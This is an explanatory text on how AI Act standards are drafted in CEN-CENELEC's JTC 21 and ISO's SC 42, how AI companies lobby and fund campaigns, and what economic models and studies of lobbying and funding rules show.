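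EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, the right to take part in writing standards but not to vote on them. The EU funds some of their work. The consumer body, ANEC, receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union federation €366,000. This money has to cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery.

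They do have some influence. The small-business organisation provides the convenor of the working group for the risk management and quality management standards. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. A count of members can show who had the opportunity to influence a text, but finding out who succeeded requires looking at who won a dispute.

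### The dispute over ISO's draft

The global bodies ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, where each participating country has one vote. A draft normally needs approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that a Huawei executive chaired SC 42 and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups.

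European committees often start from international texts. Across all subjects, about 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's are direct adoptions of international standards. This saves work and lets a company follow one standard in many countries. A company can therefore also influence a European standard by working on the international one several years earlier.

SC 42 had already produced a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee edited. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The same Microsoft employee was JTC 21's editor for quality management.

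Opponents objected to ISO's definition of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. If a recruitment tool saves an employer money but unfairly rejects some disabled applicants, ISO's definition lets the employer weigh the rejections against the savings. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not the tool is profitable.

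The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line, using what fitted and departing from it where the Act required, which resulted in EN 18286. Companies that wanted the ISO text lost the main argument, even though one of them employed the editor. The dispute still delayed the start of work on the European standard by more than a year.

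Critics say civil society has little access to SC 42, because the four organisations with a right to take part in Europe have no automatic place there. They can sometimes gain access through a national committee. ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) says that Luxembourg, for example, gives members of its AI committee access to both JTC 21 and SC 42. But following both committees takes roughly twice as much staff time, which is much harder for a consumer group to spare than for Microsoft.

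### Who gains when a standard is late?

CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the AI Act standards by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that April that the standards would not be ready until 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies changed their procedure so that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the Enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address any comments in the standard's next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)).

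This gives the small group a lot of power. If a hospital association finds a serious fault during the Enquiry, companies may already be relying on the faulty text by the time the committee corrects it. The law firm CMS reports that several members of JTC 21 warned that the changes could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC answered that the working groups would still see each draft before the Enquiry, which would remain open to everyone.

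The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) then postponed the deadline that had made speed so important, partly to allow time for the standards. Most duties on high-risk systems had been due to apply from August 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those on AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

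The postponement changed what happens if the committee fails to agree (the reversion point). Suppose a company that sells recruitment software expects to spend €3 million a year complying with the high-risk rules. Under the original timetable, if the standards were late, the company would have had to interpret the Act for itself from August 2026 and hope that regulators agreed, so it had a good reason to want a standard soon. Once postponement became likely, a late standard could mean 16 more months without the duties, which would save the company €4 million. Job applicants would go without the Act's protection for those 16 months.

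Delay doesn't favour every company. One that has already paid for compliance gets no advantage over rivals that waited, and a small firm without specialist lawyers may need a clear standard before it can plan a product.

Some people whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying the standards. A company that benefits from a delay has a motive, but that isn't evidence that it caused one, and there are other plausible reasons. Nobody had previously tried to write a harmonised standard for showing compliance with fundamental rights, and the Commission sent its first request before legislators had finished the AI Act, then amended the request in 2025. Smith points to the scale of the work and to disputes over how the committee should run and who could take part.

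If a standard is late or inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", and a company that follows them gets the same presumption of compliance. A committee that expected the Commission to do this would expect to lose control of the text if it failed to agree. A company that feared a strict Commission draft would then have a reason to compromise, while a consumer group that expected to prefer that draft might hold out.

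In February 2026, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It said it might issue guidance instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Commission values the consensus that committees produce and may not want to write so many technical documents itself. But the threat of common specifications puts little pressure on a committee whose members doubt the Commission will write them. Publishing a draft for even one subject would make the threat more credible.

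The new dates also restore some pressure, since the duties are due to begin in December 2027 whether or not every standard is ready. That pressure will be weaker if members think legislators would postpone the duties again. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new general law on standards, with clearer deadlines and more use of alternative specifications. According to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), the proposal is meant to cut the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it.

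### What research on committees can show

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe tested whether commercial stakes slow committees down. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that computers use to exchange data. The IETF took much longer to agree on standards as the internet became a big business between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe used the email addresses of people in each working group's discussions to estimate companies' share of the participation. Groups with more company participation took longer to agree.

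Standards seem to take longer when companies participate because the participants disagree over what everyone will have to adopt. A firm that has already built a product one way gains if the standard matches it, so it has a reason to hold out. Simcoe also looked at documents that IETF groups publish for information, without endorsing them as standards. Company participation did not slow those documents in the same way, which suggests that the delay isn't simply due to companies joining the groups with the hardest problems.

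The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 fits this account, and Simcoe's result suggests that other AI standards will also be slow where companies have already invested in different methods of testing or monitoring. But internet companies generally want a standard eventually, because their products need to work together. A company facing a new legal duty may prefer no standard if that delays the duty. Simcoe's study can't show how strong that motive is, or whether the companies in a slow committee made the final text better or worse.

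In *Wearing multiple hats*, Justus Baron and Olia Kanevskaia study the people who chair working groups. A chair is supposed to serve all the group's members, but is often paid by a company with a stake in the result. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because companies tend to supply chairs for subjects on which they were already making many successful proposals. A fair test has to compare a company's success before and after its employee becomes chair, allowing for how active the company was.

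Such a test would be hard to run on JTC 21 because it requires knowing who employs the members, who wrote each proposal and what the committee decided. The IETF keeps much of its discussion in public archives, which made Simcoe's study possible. The known employers of SC 42's convenors show that companies hold influential positions there, but not how many clauses would be different if other people held them.

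### Drafting without a consensus

The EU used a different method for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting of the Code of Practice, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. The chairs collected comments on three drafts and published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before the legal duties began. The chairs had to listen to participants but did not need their agreement, which probably explains much of the difference in speed.

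Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, treats this as a sign of undue influence and concludes that the largest technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on (Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*). A private meeting is a better opportunity to persuade a drafter than one comment among hundreds. But the chairs also had a practical reason to ask the only companies that train such models whether a proposed test was possible.

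The companies' strongest bargaining tool was that signing was voluntary. The Code would have been of little use if none of them had signed, so the chairs had to consider what companies would accept. But a company that refused to sign still had to follow the AI Act, and the Commission could have written common rules itself if the Code had failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta's refusal did not stop the others from using the Code, whereas a company that keeps objecting in a consensus committee can hold up the text for everyone.

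In the United States, NIST's own staff write its frameworks. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST received about 400 sets of comments on it from more than 240 organisations, and its staff decided which to accept. No company could block the framework, but the White House can order NIST to change its work. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

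NIST's documents can later acquire legal weight. A Texas law passed in 2025 gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI. NIST also began a project in 2025 to write "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comments and then offers to private standards committees. A committee that starts from one of these drafts is less likely to use a company's internal policy as the default.

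Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes reports on topics such as how to test for dangerous capabilities and when a result should trigger stronger safeguards. The reports are not binding, but an official or committee that needs a draft quickly may borrow from them because there are few other detailed texts. The White House Accord of September 2026 also calls for its signatories, most of which belong to the Forum, to develop standards together.

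The Forum's members have disclosed more than most of their competitors. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made in 2023 and 2024, and the six Forum members ranked highest. However, Meta scored zero on protecting its model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The scores depend on what companies chose to publish, and a company might sensibly keep its security measures secret. The scores also don't show that membership made any company more open.

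| Document | Who drafts it | Who approves it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 standards | Committee experts | National standards bodies, then the Commission for citation | Presumption of compliance once cited |
| Code of Practice | Independent chairs | The Commission and member states | Signatories can use it to show compliance |
| NIST frameworks | NIST staff | NIST | None, unless a law or contract refers to them |
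| SC 42 standards | Committee experts | National standards bodies | None, unless a law or contract refers to them |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | The Forum's staff and member companies | The Forum | None |

### Why companies should have a place in the room

A standard has to work in the products it covers, and the people who build those products often know things that nobody else does. Suppose a draft requires a company to record every step by which an AI agent reaches a decision. An engineer who runs the system may know, as an outside expert may not, that the model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached the answer, so the record would reassure inspectors without giving them much information. The engineer might suggest recording the agent's actions instead, which would be cheaper for the company and more useful to inspectors.

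Companies also have to apply the finished standard. If they cannot understand or follow it, they will try to comply in some other way, and regulators will have to judge each attempt separately. The Commission makes both points in its reply to the Ombudsman. It adds that if it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, AI providers could not take part.

That is a good argument against excluding companies, but it does not justify keeping members' employers secret. The committee could publish every member's employer, and require consultants to name the clients they represent, without losing any of its engineers. Readers could then see whether seven supporters of a clause worked for seven organisations or one. Some experts might speak less freely. The standards bodies, which earn money from selling standards, worry about releasing working documents, but a list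 of employers would not reveal any of the text they sell.

The Court of Justice has ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, noted in April 2026 that the ruling left open whether this right extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force the Commission to act, and the Commission maintains that the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC are a matter for those private bodies.

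## How much does lobbying change what is chosen?

A company that asks for a policy and gets it may have changed the decision, or officials may have been planning to do the same thing anyway. OpenAI wants a bigger budget for CAISI, and so do leading members of the House science committee from both parties. If Congress gives the centre more money next year, it will be hard to tell how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed. Economists and political scientists have several accounts of how lobbying works, and each suggests a different place to look for its effects.

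### Buying a decision

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994) treats tariff policy as something that a government sells. In the model, each organised industry tells the government how much it will contribute for each possible policy. The government values both contributions and national welfare, and counts each pound of welfare as worth *a* pounds of contributions. It picks the policy with the highest combined total.

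Northgate's narrow call for research, in the earlier example, cost taxpayers £10 million. It brought Northgate £3 million and was worth £6 million to everyone else, so the country as a whole lost £1 million. If *a* is 2, Northgate has to donate £2 million to the minister's party to make up for that loss, and still gains £1 million. If *a* is 5, it would have to donate £5 million to get £3 million, so it doesn't donate. In this model, a lobby is most likely to succeed when it gains a lot and the country loses little.

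Rival lobbies can also cancel each other out. In Grossman and Helpman's model, if every interest has a lobby, the government chooses the same policy it would have chosen without lobbying, though the lobbies still pay. Heavy spending is therefore poor evidence of strong influence. When Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999) fitted the model to American trade barriers, they found that the government weighted welfare many times more heavily than contributions.

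Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which fits badly with the idea that they are buying votes. To explain this, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that a lobbyist mostly gives a friendly legislator free help, such as research, draft amendments and advice on who might support them.

Suppose a member of Congress has 200 hours of staff time this month. She cares about AI testing and wildfire insurance, but an amendment on testing would take 120 hours and one on insurance would take 150. She can't do both, so she chooses insurance. Then a developer's lobbyist brings her a finished amendment on testing that her staff can check in 20 hours, and she does both. The committee now has a proposal it would not otherwise have seen, although her opinions and her vote haven't changed.

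A study of legislators' votes alone would miss this effect. The help also goes mainly to causes that can afford lobbyists. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

### What an interested expert can credibly say

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who has a stake in the decision, when the expert faces no direct penalty for lying and nobody can check the expert's claims.

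Suppose the danger from a new model is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The developer's scientist knows the level, but the official in charge doesn't. The official wants one day of testing for each point of danger. The company wants 10 days fewer, but it also wants dangerous models tested, since a disaster would hurt it too. For both, a big error is much worse than a small one.

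If the official believed exact figures, the scientist would say 50 when the truth was 60. The official would expect this and add 10 to every figure, so the scientist would say 40, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

But the scientist can credibly say "low risk" or "high risk". Suppose the official takes "low" to mean a danger below 70 and orders 35 days of testing, and takes "high" to mean a danger above 70 and orders 85 days. If the danger is 80, the company wants 70 days, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so the scientist truthfully says "high". If the danger is 60, the company wants 50 days, which is closer to 35, so she truthfully says "low". At exactly 70, the company wants 60 days, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which she says. She tells the truth because the only available lie would change the decision by more than the company wants.

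In general, if the company wants *b* fewer days than the official, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 50 + 2*b*. The scientist could credibly distinguish three levels of danger if the gap is 5 days, but she can't credibly say anything about the danger if it is 25 days or more.

Without advice, the official would order 50 days every time, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 29 days. Even this crude advice reduces that error to about 18 days. The official learns more from "high", which covers 30 points of the scale, than from "low", which covers 70, so a developer's admission that its model is dangerous deserves more attention than its reassurance. The reverse is true for a company that gains from strict rules, whose warnings deserve more suspicion.

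An official gains little from asking several developers if they all want light testing. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001) extended the model to two experts who speak in turn, and showed that a second expert adds nothing if both are biased in the same direction, but that the official always does better by hearing both if their biases are opposed. An official who has already heard from one such developer would therefore learn more from a campaigner who wants too much testing than from a second developer.

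### Paying for the research that officials read

A company can also influence officials through research that the officials believe is independent. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed how this could happen without any researcher being dishonest or changing their mind for money. Scientists study the same question with different methods, and some methods tend to give answers that an industry likes. If the industry funds the people who already use those methods, they publish more, win better jobs and train more students. After some years, the whole field leans towards the industry.

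*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, quotes a former congressional staffer who described much the same practice in AI. The staffer said companies support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs". Companies can do this by endowing professorships, paying for time off from teaching or inviting academics onto advisory boards.

In AI, universities also depend on companies for computing power and access to models. An academic who wants to study the largest models usually needs a developer's cooperation, and may drop a question that would put that cooperation at risk. Companies also hire many of the people who might otherwise do independent work. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

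Medicine gives some idea of how sponsorship might affect results. A 2017 Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other studies did. Bias need not explain the whole difference, because companies may have chosen to sponsor more promising products. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI safety research, and it would be harder to make one because researchers don't agree on what counts as a favourable result for a developer. A paper that finds a dangerous ability in a model may embarrass the company that built it, but it may also advertise how capable the model is.

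### What companies spend

Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, and OpenAI $1.53 million. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, reported $2.15 million. Each was a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in lobbying law, so its figure is not strictly comparable with theirs.

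Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Over nine months, the two companies spent about $9.4 million, almost as much as Congress gives CAISI a year. Older technology companies still spend more. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter alone, and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

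These totals cover much more than safety. Anthropic listed bills on children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI listed copyright, but also cybersecurity tests for frontier models, oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for companies that share information. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, listing a subject in a filing doesn't show which side the company took, and the amount spent doesn't show that any decision changed.

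Organisations that lobby the EU declare their lobbying budgets in its transparency register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the entries in October 2025 and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023. Meta alone declared €10 million. The register doesn't separate AI from subjects such as online advertising, so nobody can calculate how much of this went on the AI Act. Meetings on AI can be counted separately. In 2023, industry accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues.

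### An industry that campaigns against itself

AI companies and their investors have put much larger sums into American elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on a campaign as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and wealthy individuals to the industry's political groups at more than $180 million before the November 2026 midterm elections.

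The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules to override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It has raised $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's share is about seven times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

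UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives CNBC's count of what each camp had spent on congressional races by 20 October:

| | Leading the Future's network | Groups that want stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Primary elections | About $26m | $32.1m |
| General election | About $8m | $6.9m |
| Total | About $34m | $39m |

By these figures, the groups that want stronger safeguards spent slightly more on the races themselves than the groups that oppose regulation. That is hard to reconcile with Brendan Steinhauser's claim to reporters in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Steinhauser runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety.

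The companies disagree about other policies too. Anthropic has argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which would sell them, has argued against. These disagreements give officials some of the benefit that Krishna and Morgan described, because each company has a reason to point out what another has omitted. But the companies have less reason to correct each other where their interests agree, such as on keeping the right to choose their own auditors.

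OpenAI's support for a larger CAISI may also be part of a wider bargain. In March 2025, according to Exame, the company proposed relief from regulation in return for working with the US government. A better-funded centre that tests models by voluntary agreement would fit that proposal. A legislator can't tell from the funding request alone whether OpenAI wants a stronger tester or hopes voluntary testing will replace binding rules. So far, the House spending ceiling has mattered more than OpenAI's lobbying.

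### Did the campaign money work?

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who wrote a state law on AI safety, was running. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost by 39 per cent to 35. The money spent against him may have hurt him, but the result does not fit a simple rule that the bigger spender wins.

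In the general election, two committees connected with Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, they also spent over $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, who also lost. Democrats did well across the country, so these candidates might have lost whatever the AI industry did.

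Leading the Future's successes are also hard to interpret. It reserved most of its money for candidates who were already expected to win, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A donor who backs safe candidates will have a high success rate without changing any results. The donor may be hoping for gratitude, which would fit Grossman and Helpman's model, or may want to keep a friendly legislator friendly.

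Campaign ads funded by AI super PACs were often about something other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for fighting President Trump's movement, and another praised a Texas Republican as a warrior for it. Voters who chose either candidate on that basis were not expressing a view on AI.

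Campaign money could have its largest effect on politicians whom nobody attacks. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, thinks that Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators out of supporting AI safety rules. If that worked, the result would resemble the silence about air pollution that Crenson found in Gary, and no record of spending or votes would show it. Election defeats for Leading the Future make the threat less frightening. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Democrats who won after criticising the industry have promised to investigate it. Brockman withdrew a further donation of $25 million in September.

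### What interviews and news stories can show

Wei and colleagues published the most detailed study of how companies influence American AI policy in 2024. They held 17 interviews with people from government, research and civil society, four of them in Europe. Each was asked which kinds of influence mattered most, and the results were:

| Kind of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
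| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Managing what officials know | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The interviewees defined agenda-setting broadly, to include telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, proposing a company's own safety policy as the model for a law, and choosing how to measure whether a system is fair. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they have more data than anyone who might disagree.

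The interviewer showed people a list of possible kinds of influence before asking which mattered, and this may have reminded them of some they would not have thought of. The researchers found interviewees partly through personal contacts and approached no one then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the super PACs existed, so donations might rank higher today.

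Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that large companies might use to keep out smaller competitors. They also named 14 different goals for regulation. This range of goals makes capture hard to prove, because people with different goals will disagree about whether a policy harmed the public.

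In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 ways companies might capture regulation, then counted 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common argument for leaving companies alone, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

The result depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Team members had shared 25 of the 100 articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 came from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the shared articles but 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Reuters may report on lobbying too rarely, or the researchers may have shared the stories that worried them most.

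Two people read each article, and at first they recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35, they had no mechanism in common. They then discussed their differences until they agreed, which removes simple mistakes but doesn't show that two other readers would reach the same answer. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes breaking copyright or privacy law, which may be serious misconduct but need not influence any regulator.

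Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure whether lobbying changed any policy, and Wei and colleagues did not measure this either. The interviews are a good guide to what experienced people think companies do, and the news stories add many examples. Estimating the effect on decisions would require comparing many similar decisions that were lobbied to different degrees.

### Evidence from medical research and universities

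Rare diseases provide such a comparison. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat (2015) studied patients' groups that lobby for research money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their data covered 955 diseases between 1998 and 2008, according to NYU Stern, the business school where Hegde works.

Diseases with more lobbying behind them received more "soft earmarks", which are passages in a congressional committee's report that encourage an agency to study something without ordering it to. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) doesn't have to obey, but its leaders have to ask the same committee for money the following year. Lobbying groups therefore influenced scientists' funding through Congress, without having to persuade the reviewers who score grant applications. Lobbying was also more strongly linked to funding for diseases that did more harm and offered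 better scientific opportunities, which suggests that the lobbyists were partly supplying useful information.

In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), Rachel Kahn Best followed 53 diseases over 19 years and found that each extra $1,000 of lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more research money the following year. Other causes may explain some of this association. For example, a promising discovery can attract both donations to a patients' group and grants to scientists.

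In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman (2006) tried harder to separate the effect of lobbying from such causes by studying universities that lobbied Congress for money set aside for them by name. Each dollar of lobbying brought $11 to $17 if a senator from the university's state sat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, and $20 to $36 if its representative sat on the House Appropriations Committee. The return was about zero for universities with no senator or representative on either committee to put their request into the bill.

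American agencies' rules show a similar tilt. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 draft rules with the final versions. Agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. This may be because businesses made better arguments or asked for changes that were easier to grant.

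Soft earmarks of the kind Hegde and Sampat describe also exist for AI. One is the House committee's encouragement to the National Science Foundation to support research on AI's effects on society. A developer that wanted more money for one approach to safety could ask for a similar sentence naming it. That would attract far less attention than a campaign for a new law, and would give researchers a reason to adapt their applications to that approach.

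Lobbying probably doesn't affect AI safety work to the same degree as it affected NIH funding. The NIH spent nearly $30 billion a year, so it could give a rare disease a few million dollars more with little effect on other research. CAISI has $10 million, and any new task would take staff away from another. Patients' groups also want scientists to learn as much as possible about their disease, while an AI developer may not want its product examined too closely. Lobbying could therefore make the choice of AI tests worse, even though it improved the choice of diseases to study.

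In Britain a company would have to persuade ministers rather than a legislative committee, and in the EU it would have to persuade the officials who draft the work programme. The general lesson from the universities still applies in both places. Money spent on lobbying has the most effect when the lobbyist reaches the person who writes the proposal, and may have almost no effect otherwise.

### What officials lose if they stop listening

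Developers see an unreleased model months before anyone else, and they know things outsiders can't easily discover, such as how often it has misbehaved in internal use and which safeguards have failed. An official who refused to hear even "low" or "high" from the developer's scientist would again have to order the same amount of testing for every model. Much of the harm would fall on the public, because dangerous models would get too little testing and safe ones would arrive late.

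Developers can also warn officials about rules that won't work, as they can on standards committees. Suppose a draft rule requires a company to keep every conversation in which its model shows a dangerous ability. The company may have promised hospitals that it will delete their conversations within 30 days, and an official who hasn't seen those contracts won't know about the conflict. If the company can comment on the draft, the official can add an exception in an afternoon. Otherwise, the hospitals may have to stop using the model until somebody amends the rule.

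A claim that a rule is unworkable is also very convenient for a company to make. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study recalled a hearing at which former officials, then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the same problem in AI, where policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to companies with a strong interest in the outcome.

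Officials can do better than Crawford and Sobel's model suggests if they can check what they hear. A company that says a test would take six months can show its engineers' estimates, and a government tester can try a small version of the test. Paul Milgrom (1981) showed that if an expert can prove what she knows, a sceptical official can get her to reveal it by assuming the worst about anything she holds back. A developer with good safety results would then publish them to avoid being mistaken for one with bad results. This works only if the official knows the results exist. The AI Office's power to demand documents helps officials find out, and specialists on the government's own staff would help too.

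A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the stage before anyone has drafted a law may be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like. A ministry's own staff can write the first version of a rule or a call for research, then publicly ask developers what is wrong with it. The ministry would still get most of the warnings about cost and practicality without letting the companies decide what the rule is about. However, some ministries have no one who can write that first version, and a bad draft may waste months that an early conversation with an engineer would have saved.

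## Would fixing the funding rules first stop self-serving proposals?

Officials who want to learn from developers have to let them make suggestions, some of which will be self-serving. A funding rule lets developers propose what they like but changes what they gain from it. Gersbach, Hahn and Imhof (2010) worked out in *Tax Rules* when such a rule stops a bad proposal.

They begin by noting that many constitutions restrict how a government may tax people (the Texan one requires taxation to be "equal and uniform"), yet governments can direct subsidies to almost any group they like. After reunification, for example, Germany introduced a "solidarity tax" to pay for projects in the east, but everyone with an income paid it, including people who lived there.

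Gersbach and colleagues assume that no court could enforce a ban on bad projects, because it could not verify what a project is worth to each citizen. A court can, however, easily verify whether two citizens paid the same tax. The value of AI safety research is at least as hard to verify, but a court does not need to know it to enforce a rule on who pays.

### The model and its four sets of rules

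In the model, a share *p* of citizens are winners, who would each gain *Vw* from a public project. The rest are losers, who would each get *Vl*, which may be zero or negative. The project costs *k* per head. Taxes cost money to collect and discourage work, so citizens give up 1 + λ (lambda) pounds for every pound the government can spend. Gersbach and colleagues cite estimates of λ between 0.2 and 0.5.

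One of the winners proposes whether the project goes ahead, what everyone pays and who gets a subsidy. The proposal passes if at least a share *m* of citizens vote for it. A citizen votes yes if it leaves her no worse off than the reversion point, which is no project, no taxes and no subsidies. So unlike Romer and Rosenthal's agency, the proposer can't threaten anyone with a bad default, but she can buy votes with subsidies. Gersbach and colleagues mention the American health-care reform, whose backers won over some sceptical Democrats by sending money to their districts.

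Suppose a project costs £1 per head and λ is 0.25, so paying for it takes £1.25 per head in tax. Half the citizens must agree to it. A tenth of all citizens would gain £2 each and the rest nothing. The average benefit is only 20p per head, so the project is a bad one.

Without rules, the project passes. The proposer exempts the winners and another 40 per cent of citizens from tax, and charges the remaining half £2.50 each. The 40 per cent neither gain nor lose, so in this model they vote yes. The country loses £1.05 per head. If the project had harmed those voters, she could have added a subsidy to compensate them, so she can pass anything that benefits her, however bad it is for everyone else.

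Now suppose that everyone, including the proposer, must pay the same tax *t*, although subsidies can still go to anyone. The winners are too few to carry the vote, so she also needs the votes of a share *m* − *p* of citizens who are losers. Each of them gets *Vl* from the project and pays *t*, and so needs a subsidy of *t* − *Vl* to break even. The tax has to cover the project, these subsidies and the waste:

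*t* = (1 + λ)[*k* + (*m* − *p*)(*t* − *Vl*)]

The tax appears on both sides because the people who receive subsidies also pay for them. Solving for *t* gives the amount that Gersbach and colleagues call *V\**:

*V\** = (1 + λ)(*k* − (*m* − *p*)*Vl*) / (1 − (1 + λ)(*m* − *p*))

In the example, the project alone requires a tax of £1.25. Refunding that to 40 per cent of citizens takes another 50p per head, which requires 62.5p in tax. But those citizens pay the extra tax too, so their subsidy has to rise again. Each round adds half as much as the one before, and the tax settles at £2.50. A winner who gains £2 won't pay £2.50 to get it, so she doesn't propose the project.

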